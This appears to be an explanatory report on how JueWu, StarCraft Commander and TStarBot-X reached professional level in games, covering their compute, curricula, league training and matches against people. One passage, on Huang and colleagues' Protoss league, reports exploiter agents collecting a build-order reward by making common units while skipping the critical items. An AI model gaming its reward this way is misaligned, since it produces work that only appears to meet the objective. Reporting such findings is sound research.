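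Ye and colleagues compared drafting methods over 1,000 matches per pair. Teams drafted by tree search won 86% of games on average against randomly picked teams, and 68% against teams made by always taking the available hero with the highest win rate. The same agent played both sides, so 68% is a large gain from the draft alone.

### What it cost

The 40-hero agent trained for 336 hours on 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPU cores. This came to 4,480 GPU-days, about 8% of what Rerun used, but the game was simpler and the network was about a ninth of the size.

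Those 320 GPUs were a small part of Tencent's cluster, which had 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs and 250,000 CPU cores and could run six or seven such experiments at once. Tencent used that capacity to compare its curriculum with random line-ups on equal hardware. The target was the rating of an agent trained with only ten heroes.

| Heroes | Method | Fixed line-ups | Distillation | Random line-ups | Total |
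|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Random line-ups only | – | – | 192 h | 192 h |
| 20 | Curriculum | 72 h | 48 h | 24 h | 144 h |
| 40 | Random line-ups only | – | – | over 480 h | over 480 h |
| 40 | Curriculum | 144 h | 48 h | 144 h | 336 h |

With 20 heroes, the curriculum cut training time by a quarter. With 40 heroes, it finished in 336 hours, while training on random line-ups was still about 400 Elo points below the target when Tencent stopped it after 480 hours. On the usual Elo scale, a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

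This comparison is better evidence for an algorithmic improvement than the difference between OpenAI's two runs, because the same team ran both methods on the same game and hardware, and only the order of training differed. Rerun benefited from ten months of experience that OpenAI Five didn't have. However, Ye and colleagues give only one time for each method, so the variation between runs is unknown. The random method was also Tencent's own version of OpenAI's method, and Tencent had more reason to tune the curriculum.

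Going from 20 to 40 heroes multiplied the number of line-ups by about 4,600, while the curriculum's training time rose by a factor of 2.3, so the agent clearly learned things about heroes that carried over to new combinations. Training the teachers took twice as long because there were twice as many of them, distillation took the same 48 hours, and the random phase took six times as long. If the random phase kept growing at that rate, it would take up most of the training time for a much larger pool.

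The 4,480 GPU-days are for one successful run. The four runs in the table took at least 1,152 hours in total, or 15,360 GPU-days, more than three times as much. Tencent also tested the value heads, dual-clip PPO and other components at the same scale. A team copying JueWu could skip most of these experiments, much as Rerun skipped OpenAI Five's.

### How well it played

Between 13 February and 30 April 2020, JueWu played weekly matches against professional teams on version 1.53 of Honor of Kings. The professionals could choose from the 40 heroes, and Tencent encouraged them to pick their best ones and vary their strategies. The game's other rules were unchanged, and players could buy any item. JueWu won 40 of the 42 matches (95.2%). Ye and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at 83.8% to 99.4%.

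An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 of its matches against professionals. There were too few matches to conclude that the larger hero pool made JueWu weaker, since a perfect record in 30 matches is compatible with a true win rate as low as 88%.

Tencent tried to keep JueWu's speed close to a human's. JueWu's reaction time was about 193 milliseconds, and it averaged 80.5 actions per minute (APM), against 80.3 for top players. It spent 5% of the time above 300 APM, against 4% for the humans. JueWu therefore did not win by issuing far more commands, though it may still have had an advantage in precision, since each of its actions could be exactly aimed.

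JueWu seldom opened the way human teams usually do, with a marksman in the bottom lane, a warrior in the top and a mage in the middle. A professional coach called its way of dividing resources a bit weird but effective, and said that copying some of it slightly increased his team's gold and experience in certain phases of the game.

From 1 to 5 May 2020, Tencent also put JueWu into the live game. Only players at about the High King rank could take part, and they could play as often as they liked. Tencent offered an honorary title and in-game rewards for beating it. JueWu won 627,280 of 642,047 games, or 97.7%.

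The South China Morning Post described the event somewhat differently, as a challenge open to anyone, with six difficulty levels. Players told the newspaper that the game became really hard at the fourth level. The two accounts are consistent if the general public played weaker versions and the 642,047 games were against the full-strength one. Ye and colleagues do mention that Tencent had released weaker versions for players of all levels.

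This public test was much larger than OpenAI's, which had 7,257 games, and it gave people plenty of chances to look for weaknesses. They won nearly 15,000 games and soon shared tips for beating the AI, such as attacking hard and taking turrets quickly. A single strong player with many attempts might find a method that a professional team meeting JueWu once a week would miss. But JueWu won 97.7% of its games against determined top-ranked players, so no such method worked reliably for most of them.

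### After 2020

Ye and colleagues were already training an agent for all 101 heroes then in the game when they published the 40-hero results. At ten heroes per teacher, the first phase alone would have needed ten teachers and 360 hours on the same hardware. Gao and colleagues ran all their experiments with more than 100 heroes, so Tencent had an agent that could play the full pool by 2023. They don't say how much computing it took to train that agent.

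They do give figures for adapting it to work with human teammates. Their method let humans and agents exchange simple commands, each made up of a place on the map, something to do there and a time limit of 20 seconds. The main stages of training were:

- 26 hours on 8 P40 GPUs, to learn what commands humans give;
- 48 hours on 560 V100 GPUs and 63,000 CPU cores, to learn to carry out commands;
- 24 hours on 680 V100 GPUs and 70,000 CPU cores, to learn which commands to follow.

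The two larger stages used 1,800 GPU-days in total, 40% of what the 40-hero agent had used, even though they started from a trained agent. Most research groups still didn't have enough compute to add one new skill to a strong agent.

The tests with human teammates also give some idea of the full-pool agent's strength. Mixed teams of humans and ordinary agents, without the new commands, played against a fixed team of five agents with the same ability as WuKong. Five such agents would win half their games against this team. Replacing one of them with a top-1% human lowered the win rate to 42%, replacing two lowered it to 26%, and replacing three lowered it to 8%. Some of this drop came from poor coordination rather than the humans' own play. When the agents could exchange commands with their teammates, the win rates rose to 54%, 39% and 18%. The 15 human players were strong amateurs, so the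 test does not show whether the full-pool agent could repeat the 2020 results against professional teams.

In their 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues trained agents both to win and to help a human teammate achieve personal goals, such as a better individual score. They estimated how well the human would do alongside the ordinary agent, then rewarded the new agent only for improving on that estimate. To fit the extra information into the existing network, they used OpenAI's surgery technique and added randomly initialised units to one of its layers.

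Tencent also opened part of the game to outside researchers. *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a free one-against-one version with 20 heroes. Training an agent to beat the game's built-in AI, which plays at Gold level, an entry level for humans, took about six hours on one V100 GPU and 128 CPU cores. That level is far below professional play, but the hardware is within reach of a university lab.

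Their results also bear on how much fresh data an agent needs. They kept the single GPU and varied the number of CPU cores that played the game. With fewer cores, the learner had to use each sample more times.

| CPU cores | Uses of each sample | Hours to beat the built-in AI | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.8 | 6.2 | 790 |
| 256 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 430 |
| 512 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 550 |
| 2,048 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1,820 |

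Using each sample five times instead of about once slowed training by only 20% and saved 70% of the CPU time. In OpenAI's Dota 2 tests, using data two or three times had halved the speed of learning. The difference may come from the task, which has one hero on each side and a weak opponent to beat. The training method may also have helped, since Wei and colleagues followed the set-up of Tencent's 2019 agent. OpenAI's need for constant fresh data doesn't apply in every case, and a team that can reuse data can save a lot of CPU time.

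Wei and colleagues also found that agents trained on one hero did not generalise well to others, a problem the curriculum had dealt with by training on every hero.

Some later work needs even less hardware because it avoids playing the game during training. *Hokoff* (2024) provides recorded one-against-one and three-against-three games, and each training run on them takes 9 or 20 hours on a single T4, a modest data-centre GPU. *MOBA-VL* (2026) describes an agent that plays from screenshots, whereas JueWu received thousands of numbers directly from the game engine. The agent learned from just over 2,000 minutes of play with a single hero, Daji. Some of this play came from livestreams, for which a second model inferred the player's button presses.

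## How did StarCraft Commander beat professionals with less computing than AlphaStar?

StarCraft Commander (SCC), built by the Beijing company inspir.ai, played two Chinese professionals on 21 June 2020 and won all four games. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) report in *SCC* that its training used an order of magnitude less computing than AlphaStar's. SCC saved computing with a leaner network, far fewer training games and a quicker way of producing opponents for its league. Its task was also much narrower, because its reinforcement learning covered only Terran against Terran on one map, Triton.

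### A project in parallel with AlphaStar

The inspir.ai team developed SCC around the time of DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, which explained AlphaStar's main ideas but left out most of the details. The team copied the overall approach, imitation learning followed by league training, and ran its own experiments to work out the details. At the NeurIPS conference that year, visitors could play against SCC agents of various strengths and styles in a demonstration that Wang and Peng (2019) outline in *SCC*. The full paper appeared at ICML, another machine learning conference, in July 2021.

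SCC still benefited from DeepMind's later work. Its final training relied on the statistic z, a summary of a human game's build order and units, which DeepMind introduced in the October 2019 version of AlphaStar. The SCC team therefore got one of its most useful tools without running the experiments behind it.

Like the January version of AlphaStar, SCC received all visible units at once instead of moving a camera. This made its task easier, since Vinyals and colleagues found that agents are weaker when they play through a camera. AlphaStar's results give little support to Wang and colleagues' description of Terran as one of the harder races for AI to learn. AlphaStar's Terran agent finished with a higher rating than its Zerg agent. After imitation learning alone, Terran was the best of the three, at 3,947 MMR against 3,607 for Protoss and 3,544 for Zerg.

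### A leaner network

A learner receives, stores and processes a description of the game for every step it trains on, so a smaller description reduces the work at each stage. Much of the description is the minimap, a coarse picture of the whole map in six layers, which show things like terrain height and where units can walk. AlphaStar's minimap is 128 × 128 cells, while StarCraft Commander's is 64 × 64, a quarter of the size. The smaller minimap cut the data in each sample by 49.5%, which implies that the larger one had made up about two thirds of it. In imitation learning, agents performed almost identically with either size.

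The team also simplified the part of the network that picks the type of action, such as moving, attacking or training a unit. AlphaStar uses a stack of 16 blocks of layers for this choice, while SCC uses a single layer. The simpler version again imitated humans about as well.

Other changes aimed to make the network learn more from each game:

- **Units in three groups.** AlphaStar feeds all units into one transformer, a network in which each unit's description draws on the descriptions of the others. SCC separates its own units, enemy units and neutral ones, and learns separately how units relate within each group and between groups.
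- **Attention pooling.** The network has to reduce its descriptions of many units to one short summary. AlphaStar takes a plain average, so an idle worker counts as much as a soldier in the middle of a fight. SCC uses a weighted average and learns the weights.
- **Targets that depend on the action.** SCC learns a different rule for choosing the target of each type of action.

For the last of these, SCC gives every possible target u a score,

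score(q, u) = vᵀ tanh(W[q; u]),

where q is the network's summary of the current decision, W is a learned matrix and v a learned vector. In the standard version of this formula, v is the same for all actions. SCC has a separate v for each type of action, so repairing can favour damaged friendly units while attacking favours enemies nearby.

Wang and colleagues tested these designs in imitation learning, where they could compare two networks without running a league. They expected designs that did well there to do well in reinforcement learning too, and DeepMind chose AlphaStar's components the same way. Wang's team measured the savings in data and parameters, but not in training time.

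SCC's final network has 49 million parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million. Most of the difference is in the value function, which has 84 million parameters in AlphaStar. SCC's value function adds few parameters because it shares the policy's layers up to and including the memory layer. The smaller model also leaves room in GPU memory for larger batches.

Imitation learning produces a policy but no value function, so SCC's value estimates were close to noise when reinforcement learning began, which made training unstable. The team froze the policy for the first 50 updates and trained only the value function until its estimates became usable.

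Sharing layers between the policy and the value function may have put SCC at a disadvantage. AlphaStar's value function also saw the opponent's side of the game. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, Vinyals and colleagues found that agents won 82% of games when trained with this information and 22% without it. A value function that reads the policy's memory layer gets only the information available to the player, and Wang and colleagues mention no extra input. If SCC did without the opponent's view, it reached professional level without an input that greatly raised AlphaStar's win rate.

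### Learning from fewer human games

SCC learned to imitate human players from 105,034 recorded games, about a ninth of AlphaStar's 971,000. SCC played only Terran, so every game in its set included a Terran player. The games came from players rated above 4,300, while AlphaStar's threshold was 3,500.

The team trained the same network on different sets of games to find out how much data it needed for imitation. They then measured how often each agent beat the elite bot, the strongest built-in AI that doesn't cheat. DeepMind puts this bot at around the level of a human gold player, far below a professional.

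| Recorded games | Players' ratings | Batch size | Peak win rate against the elite bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,638 | above 4,300 | 3,850 | just over 70% |
| 15,579 | above 4,300 | 3,850 | about 75% |
| 105,034 | above 4,300 | 3,850 | just over 70% |
| 17,173 | above 5,300 | 3,850 | about 85% |
| 105,034, then 3,458 wins | above 4,300, then above 5,500 | 15,400 | over 97% |

The agent trained on 4,638 games did about as well as the one trained on 105,034. The agent with fewer games got worse soon after its peak, probably because it had begun to memorise them. After the same number of updates, it had gone through each game about 23 times as often as the other agent. Early versions of SCC had done worse even with more data, so Wang and colleagues credit the improved network for the result.

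Training on games from better players helped much more than adding games from weaker ones. With training sets of similar size, raising the minimum rating from 4,300 to 5,300 increased the peak win rate by about ten percentage points.

The full set of games became useful only with a larger batch. Doubling the batch size to 7,700 made the agent learn faster and reach a higher peak, but it also doubled the data processed in each update. The final imitation run used a batch four times as large as in the first comparisons and ran for about twice as many updates, so it processed roughly eight times as much data. Part of the jump from 70% to 97% therefore came from extra computing.

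AlphaStar's Protoss agent had made a similar gain, from 87% to 96%, when DeepMind ended its imitation learning by training it on games won by very strong players. SCC matched that result with much less data, but two agents that both beat a weak bot almost every time may differ a lot in strength. SCC's imitation agent lost most of its games to the strongest cheating bot, which sees the whole map and gathers resources faster. It won 29% of those games against Terran on Triton, and about 10% against the other two races.

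Reinforcement learning depended on imitation mainly for variety. When the imitation agent played 400 games against itself, its choices of buildings and units varied in much the same way as in 400 human games. The most common choice in both sets of games was three command centres and five barracks. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much reinforcement learning a better imitation agent saves, so the effect on total computing is unknown.

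### Agent branching

SCC used PPO for reinforcement learning, as OpenAI Five had, while AlphaStar had used its own method. SCC's rewards followed AlphaStar's pattern, including extra rewards for following a z. Each z came from a human Terran-against-Terran game on Triton.

Plain self-play wasn't enough, so the team built a league of main agents and exploiters. As the league grew stronger, new exploiters took longer to train because they started from the imitation agent. By the end, SCC's main agents were more than 1,500 Elo points above that starting point. On the usual Elo scale, a player 1,500 points behind wins about one game in 5,600. The true gap may be different, since the team added up the differences between successive versions. An exploiter that learns only from wins and losses, and almost never wins, gets hardly any information about what works.

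AlphaStar's main exploiters had the same problem, because DeepMind also reset them to the imitation agent after each round. To address this, DeepMind let exploiters that were losing badly practise against older copies of the main agents. SCC's team instead changed which agent the exploiters started from.

The main agent's strength depended on which strategy z it was trying to follow. Against a copy of itself that was free to choose its own strategy, it won between 35% and 65% of games, depending on the z. It also followed each z only roughly, probably because there were hundreds of them and few examples of each.

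Agent branching makes use of both observations. It works as follows:

1. Copy the current main agent.
2. Give the copy a particular z, or a small set of them. To get a strong exploiter quickly, choose the z with the highest win rate against the main agent.
3. Train the copy with a reward for winning and a frequent reward for following the z.

The new exploiter can start by winning up to 65% of its games instead of almost none. It already plays well and only has to improve at one strategy. The reward for following the z also arrives throughout the game, so the exploiter learns even from games it loses.

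Wang and colleagues give the reaper rush as an example. Reapers are fast Terran soldiers available early in the game, and a rush sends them into the enemy's base before it has much of a defence. Human players often use this strategy, and it works very well when carried out precisely. An exploiter rewarded only for winning is unlikely to find it, because a clumsy rush usually fails and puts the attacker behind. Agent branching let the team steer exploiters towards the rush until they were good at it. The main agent then had to learn to stop them, and it later defended well against reaper rushes by human players.

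DeepMind's January 2019 system already used part of this idea. According to DeepMind, its league created new agents by copying existing ones and gave some of them the extra goal of building more of a particular unit. A z is a more detailed instruction because it covers a whole build order from a real game.

A copy of the main agent also starts with the same habits, so it may miss attacks that a less similar opponent would try. Steering with z partly makes up for this, but only for strategies that appear in the human games.

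It is unclear how much computing agent branching saved. Wang and colleagues describe what they saw while training the league but report no league trained without branching for comparison. DeepMind, by contrast, measured how much each kind of exploiter added to AlphaStar's rating. Han, Xiong and colleagues make a similar criticism in *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a rival StarCraft project at Tencent. They say that a Terran AI, evidently SCC, lacks a thorough assessment of its changes to AlphaStar.

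### Three main agents

The exploiters needed less computing, so the team used the computing this freed for extra main agents. AlphaStar had one main agent for each race, while SCC had three for Terran alone.

| | Starting point | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent 1 | Imitation agent | About 58 days |
| Main agent 2 | Imitation agent, joining about 15 days later | About 43 days, if it trained to the end |
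| Main agent 3 | Copy of main agent 1 | About 15 days |

All three ended with Elo scores above 1,500 and played differently from one another, including the two that started from the same imitation agent. This gave the league more variety. It also made SCC harder to prepare for, because the team picked one of the three at random for each game of its test matches.

Main agent 2 took about 15 days to reach the level that main agent 1 had reached in about 30. It may have learned faster because a league of strong opponents already existed. The team may also have improved its training methods in the meantime, in which case main agent 2 benefited from hindsight, as OpenAI's Rerun had.

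### The computing figures

Wang and colleagues support their claim of using an order of magnitude less computing with figures for a single agent. Their comparison uses both versions of AlphaStar, which the table lists separately.

| Per agent | SCC | AlphaStar, October 2019 | AlphaStar, January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games running at once | 1,000 | 16,000 | Not published |
| Agent steps processed per second | 800 | 50,000 | Not published |
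| Training time | Up to 58 days | 44 days | 14 days |
| Years of play | 30 | About 1,100 (estimate) | Up to 200 |
| Hardware | Not published | 32 TPUs | 16 TPUs |

The paper compares SCC's 30 years of play with AlphaStar's 200. The 200 years are for the January version, which trained for two weeks on half as many chips per agent as the October version. The 16,000 games and 50,000 steps per second are for the October version, whose agents each played for about 1,100 years, as estimated earlier from its step rate. So the comparison in years of play makes SCC's saving look much smaller than the other two figures do.

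The figure of 30 years is approximate. SCC chose a new action about every 420 milliseconds on average, so 800 steps per second make 336 seconds of play per second of training. That would be about 53 years over 58 days, or roughly 36 years over the 39 or so days that the three main agents trained on average. The 30 years are therefore probably typical of an agent, not the total for the one that trained longest.

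The step rates are not quite comparable either. Every 180 seconds, an SCC agent gathered 144,000 new steps, or 800 per second, trained on them several times and then discarded them. AlphaStar's 50,000 steps per second counts each step twice, so its rate of new steps was 25,000 per second. If SCC used each step four times, for example, its learners processed 3,200 steps per second, compared with AlphaStar's 50,000.

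The paper doesn't give the number of GPUs, which would settle much of this question. It also omits the numbers of CPU cores and exploiters, so readers can't calculate the league's total computing from the figures for one agent. A league with many exploiters would have used several times as much computing as its main agents.

The paper describes one way the SCC team made better use of its hardware. A league accumulates hundreds of frozen agents as opponents, and most sit idle at any given moment. The SCC team ran them all on one shared pool of machines. A scheduler gave more of the pool to the agents that were in demand, and when GPUs ran short, CPUs took over some of the work.

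SCC used less computing partly because its task was smaller. Wang and colleagues say they kept to one race to reduce computing and evaluation effort. Four of AlphaStar's 12 agents learned each race, so a league for a single race would have needed about a third of the hardware. Its agents would also have had an easier task if, like SCC's, they had faced one opposing race instead of three.

### The matches

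The team had no access to Battle.net, where DeepMind had tested AlphaStar, so it invited players from the Korean server. Each played five games against SCC at a different stage of its training. All games were Terran against Terran on the Triton map, in version 4.10.0 of StarCraft II.

| Opponent's rating (MMR) | Opponent's league | SCC's days of training | Score (SCC first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | Diamond | 23 | 5–0 |
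| 5,000 | Master | 30 | 4–1 |
| 5,500 | Grandmaster | 39 | 3–2 |
| 5,200 | Grandmaster | 47 | 5–0 |

SCC won 17 of the 20 games. In some of them, the team asked the players to try "cheese", risky surprise attacks that work only against an unprepared opponent, and SCC defended well.

Five games give little evidence of how much better one player is than another. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game would still win all five about one time in 20. The agent also changed between matches, so the 17–3 record combines results from more than one version. Both Grandmasters had ratings well below the 6,048 that AlphaStar's Terran agent reached, although ratings from the Korean and European servers may not be directly comparable.

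In a harder test at the June 2020 event, SCC's final main agents played a best-of-three match against each of two professionals, TIME and TooDming, and won both 2–0.

TIME is Li Peinan, a Terran player, so he was playing his own race. He later changed his playing name to Oliveira and became world champion in February 2023, according to The China Project's *Chinese StarCraft player Li Peinan scores historic win against all odds* (2023). The commentator Dan Stemkoski told the outlet that Li had been China's best player since at least 2019 but a mid-tier professional for years, and called his title a gigantic upset. In 2020, Li was a strong professional but not a favourite to win a world title.

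TooDming (Huang Hui Ming) won the most prize money from 2015 to 2017, more than $28,000 each year, according to Esports Earnings. He won about $10,600 in 2019 and nothing in 2020 or 2021. Wang and colleagues don't say which race he normally played, and he was at a disadvantage if it wasn't Terran.

SCC's four wins in four games are strong evidence that it could compete with professionals in this version of the game, but not that it was better than them. A player with a 47% chance of winning each game would win four in a row about one time in 20.

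SCC's average speed rose during training from 250 to about 400 actions per minute, with peaks just under 1,000. Wang and colleagues call this comparable to top human players, and MaNa had averaged 390 in his games against AlphaStar. Human counts often include repeated keystrokes that have no effect, so an AI with the same count may perform more useful actions. Unlike the October AlphaStar, SCC had no fixed limit on its actions. Its speed was limited by a delay of about 100 milliseconds to process each observation, plus the wait it chose between actions.

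TIME and TooDming were more impressed by SCC's strategy than its speed. They praised how it kept expanding its economy while constantly harassing its opponent, but thought its control of individual units could still improve. Against TIME, SCC built many Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground, and used them as ground troops. Human players seldom did this, and some copied it afterwards.

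The team also tested whether SCC's skill carried over beyond its one match-up and map. SCC played 100 games against each built-in AI for each opposing race, on Triton and two other maps, one of which, Catalyst, was missing even from the imitation data. It won at least 96 of every 100 games against the strongest cheating bot, which had beaten the imitation agent most of the time. Some of its ability against Protoss and Zerg must have come from imitation learning, which included games against both, but reinforcement learning against Terran alone clearly improved it. Wang and colleagues report no games against humans playing Protoss or Zerg.

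## Why did a small copy of AlphaStar fail, and what did TStarBot-X change?

Wang and colleagues didn't show how a league like SCC's would have done without their changes to AlphaStar's recipe. Han and colleagues at Tencent ran something close to that experiment. They rebuilt AlphaStar's league on the hardware they had, and within days its agents were relying on one or two early attacks. They then changed the training method and trained TStarBot-X on the same hardware, and it beat two Grandmasters.

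### A league at a thirtieth of the speed

The copy, which Han and colleagues call AlphaStar Surrogate, learned only Zerg against Zerg on one map, Kairos Junction. Its league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Training used 144 Nvidia V100 GPUs, 96 for learning and 48 for running the policies.

| | AlphaStar | Tencent's league |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the learners processed per second | about 599,000 | about 20,000 |
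| New steps per second | about 300,000 | about 4,100 |
| Uses of each step | 2 | about 5 |
| CPU cores | 50,400 | 13,440 |
| Games running at once | 192,000 | 6,720 |
| Network parameters | 139 million | 20 million |

Tencent's league therefore processed experience at 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate and generated it at 1/73. The gap per race was smaller because AlphaStar's league trained three races. For each race, Tencent processed about 1/10 as many steps per second and generated about 1/24 as many. Its agents also had only one opposing race and one map to learn.

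Part of the shortfall came from how the team ran the game rather than from the size of its cluster. Tencent had more than a quarter as many CPU cores as DeepMind, but each core produced only about a twentieth as many new steps. Tencent partly compensated by using each step about five times.

Most of the reduction in network size came from the value function. AlphaStar's value function takes the opponent's side of the game in full detail as input, while Tencent's takes a short list of statistics about the opponent, such as unit counts and upgrades. Tencent's adds only 2.75 million parameters to the policy's and still uses some of the hidden information that helped AlphaStar so much in training.

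### How the copy failed

The league improved, but it stayed weak and narrow. In several repeated runs, the main agent settled within a few days on an early attack, either a rush with Zerglings (small, fast units that need few resources) or a push with the sturdier Roaches. The other agents in the league also built few kinds of units. In one five-day run, nearly everything the league produced was one of five early units, and it gradually stopped building other Zerg units. An earlier run of more than 20 days, with a different version of the network, ended up with much the same units.

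Han and colleagues attribute the failure to too little exploration, which is plausible given the league's design. After each reset to the imitation agent, DeepMind gave a main exploiter about 4 billion steps, roughly a day on its hardware, to catch up with the main agent. If Tencent had split its cluster evenly among five agents, those steps would have taken 11 or 12 days.

Shorter training periods left the exploiters weak, and the gap between them and the main agent grew because the main agent was never reset to its starting point. Against only weak opponents, the main agent can keep winning with one attack and has little reason to learn anything else. Early attacks are also the easiest strategies to find because they require few correct decisions and produce results within minutes, whereas a strategy built on late-game units loses until the agent can carry out all of it.

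The statistic z was meant to keep play varied, but in Tencent's league it gradually lost its effect on the main agent. The agent's build orders drifted away from the human ones it was supposed to follow, and giving it a different z barely changed its play. The team tried rewarding the agent for following z in every game instead of a quarter of them. Over two days of training, it stayed closer to the human build orders but improved much more slowly.

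Zerg against Zerg may also allow little variety. The Tencent team reviewed the full-scale AlphaStar's games against humans and found that in every Zerg-against-Zerg game, its agent built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. If a few unit types are enough to win, some of the narrowness that Han and colleagues saw would have appeared at any scale.

The Zerg match-up can't be the whole explanation, because another Tencent team had the same trouble with Protoss. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues trained a copy of AlphaStar's league for ten days with 64 V100s per agent. Each agent processed about 11,000 steps per second, nearly three times the rate per agent in Tencent's Zerg league, but the exploiters still gradually stopped threatening the main agent. The team also trained an improved league. Against every model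 from both leagues, the copy's main agent won 70% of games on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent. The improved league's main agent won 84% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent.

They also measured how hard unusual strategies are to learn. They gave exploiters six rare build orders of 16 to 20 items each and used AlphaStar's method of rewarding them for following these. After 400 million steps, none of the exploiters built the last item on its list. Huang and colleagues found that agents tended to collect the reward by making the common soldiers on a list and skipping the critical items. They changed the reward so that it stopped at the first mistake, and added a direct push towards the item the agent had missed. After the same number of steps, exploiters that had built everything else correctly built the last item 50% to 80% of the time.

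### A better start from human games

Like AlphaStar, TStarBot-X began by imitating people, using 309,571 recorded games of Zerg against Zerg. Plain imitation learning on this data produced a poor agent. Much of a game consists of waiting and routine commands, while an important decision, such as starting a key building, may come up once or not at all.

The team corrected for this with importance sampling, which shows the network some kinds of data more often than others. It worked as follows:

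- "Do nothing" steps got a weight of 0.2.
- The "smart" command, whose effect depends on what the player clicks, got a weight of 0.25.
- An action that occurred less than once per game on average got a weight equal to the number of games divided by the number of occurrences, up to a limit of 10.

An action that appeared once every five games therefore counted five times. Because the network has a memory, it learns from runs of consecutive steps. The team therefore picked whole runs according to their total weight, then weighted the steps within them.

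Importance sampling raised the win rate against the elite bot from 68% to 85%. Further training on 1,500 games, each with at least one player rated above 6,200, raised it to 90%. The main imitation run took 43 hours on 144 GPUs, or about 260 GPU-days, which is about 3% of the GPU time later used for reinforcement learning.

### Exploiters with a head start

Diversified league training, the team's name for its new league, gives exploiters better places to start than the general imitation agent.

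First, the team made six specialised imitation agents by training the general one further on selected human games. Each selection featured a particular unit or strategy:

- Hydralisks, which shoot at both ground and air units;
- Mutalisks, which are fast flyers;
- Brood Lords or Ultralisks, the heavy late-game units;
- the Nydus Network, a set of tunnels that move troops across the map;
- early Roaches without any Zerglings first;
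- a rush with workers.

The team then added three kinds of exploiter to AlphaStar's.

| Exploiter | What it trains from at each reset |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar's main exploiter | The general imitation agent |
| Specific exploiter | One of the six specialised imitation agents |
| Evolutionary exploiter | The earlier evolutionary exploiter with the best win rate against the main agent |
| Adaptive evolutionary exploiter | An earlier adaptive exploiter that wins 20–50% of games against the main agent |

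A specific exploiter still starts out weaker than the main agent, but it has a smaller space to search. For example, it can already build Mutalisks and only has to learn when to attack and how to control them.

The two evolutionary kinds of exploiter keep what earlier exploiters learned, so their training can add up over many periods. But because an evolutionary exploiter always continues the strongest line, it can become very good at one trick and add several similar, strong opponents to the league in quick succession. The team saw this cause sudden changes in the main agent's predictions of whether it would win.

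The adaptive version continues training an exploiter that the main agent beats, but not easily. If two candidates win 48% and 40% of their games against the main agent, it continues the first because its win rate is closer to 50%. If the only candidate already wins more than half, the adaptive exploiter restarts from the imitation-trained model and looks for something new. Unlike SCC's branched exploiters, neither kind of evolutionary exploiter starts as a copy of the main agent.

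### Rules for known counters

More varied opponents are useful only if the main agent can find ways to counter them. Some counters in StarCraft II take several steps. Hydralisks are good against Mutalisks, but a Zerg player can build them only after upgrading the main base to a Lair and then building a Hydralisk den. A human learns this from the game's descriptions and a few matches, but an agent has to discover it by chance, and it chooses to upgrade to a Lair perhaps once in the thousands of steps in a game.

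Rule-guided policy search tells the agent the answer in such situations. The team wrote a few if-then rules by hand, such as upgrading to a Lair on seeing signs of Mutalisks, or making Overseers, which can see hidden units, on seeing signs of Lurkers, which attack from underground. During training, the agent pays an extra penalty:

penalty(s) = KL(rule(s) ‖ policy(s)) if s is one of the chosen situations, and 0 otherwise.

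KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. When a rule recommends a single action, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the chance that the agent takes that action. The penalty is about 6.9 at p = 0.1% and about 0.1 at p = 90%, so it pushes the agent strongly to try a counter it would otherwise almost never attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning then teaches the agent when the counter is worth using and how to carry it out. A rule doesn't have to recommend the best possible action, and the team could drop the penalty once the agent had explored all of these situations.

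The rules give the agent knowledge that it would otherwise need more computation to learn. They also make TStarBot-X less general than AlphaStar, since someone who knows the game has to decide which situations matter.

### Staying close to its recent self

The last change, divergence-augmented policy optimization, limits how fast an agent's play can shift. Training saved a copy of each agent about every 12 hours and penalized the agent when its action probabilities differed greatly from those of its last saved copy.

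AlphaStar has a similar penalty for drifting away from the imitation agent, but the imitation agent never changes, so the penalty keeps pulling the training agent back towards its early play even after it has improved. Tencent's new penalty uses a reference that is updated as the agent trains. PPO also limits change, but only from one update to the next, so small changes can still add up to a large one over half a day.

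Han and colleagues added this penalty only for the last 15 days of their 57-day run, and saw the main agent improve markedly faster from then on.

### What the tests measured

| Change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Imitation with and without it | Win rate against the elite bot rose from 68% to 85% |
| New exploiter roles | Five days against AlphaStar's roles, on the same hardware | Many more kinds of units and buildings across the league |
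| z rewards in every game, not a quarter | Two days, without exploiters | Closer to human build orders, much slower improvement |
| PPO in place of AlphaStar's main learning method | Five days | Little difference |
| Penalty for leaving its recent self | Before and after day 42 of the main run | Markedly faster improvement |

The test of exploiter roles measured the problem the team had set out to fix and kept the hardware the same. But it counted units, and a league can produce many kinds of units without its main agent getting stronger.

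The team therefore tested whether the main agent could apply what it had learned from the strategies it had faced. It played 100 games against each of several opponents with different strategies. It made more Overseers against Lurkers and large numbers of Hydralisks against Mutalisks. Against itself, it preferred Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers. It chose these responses without being given a z, but the hand-written rules had taught it to prepare for Mutalisks and Lurkers, so the results don't show that the new exploiters caused these responses.

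The penalty test compares two stages of one run. The league's opponents also changed between those stages, so the size of the penalty's own effect is uncertain.

The new league also had side effects. At one stage, the main agent built anti-air defences whenever its opponent walled off its base, even before seeing any aircraft. It had learned to do this against a strong exploiter that used the wall to hide early Mutalisks, and it did the same against other opponents.

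### The matches against humans

TStarBot-X's full run used 144 GPUs for 57 days, or about 8,200 GPU-days, nearly twice what Tencent's JueWu used to learn 40 heroes. AlphaStar used about 135,000 TPU core-days to learn three races. The reduction in CPU use was much smaller, from AlphaStar's 2.2 million core-days to about 770,000.

The paper has two versions, each with its own set of human results. The first version, from November 2020, covers an earlier run that had reached its 33rd day on 288 GPUs, and the updated version covers the 57-day run. All the human opponents in the first version played Zerg on Kairos Junction.

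| Paper | Opponent's league | Days of training | Score (TStarBot-X first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Diamond | 8 | 4–0 |
| First version | Master | 25 | 5–0 |
| First version | Master | 33 | 4–1 |
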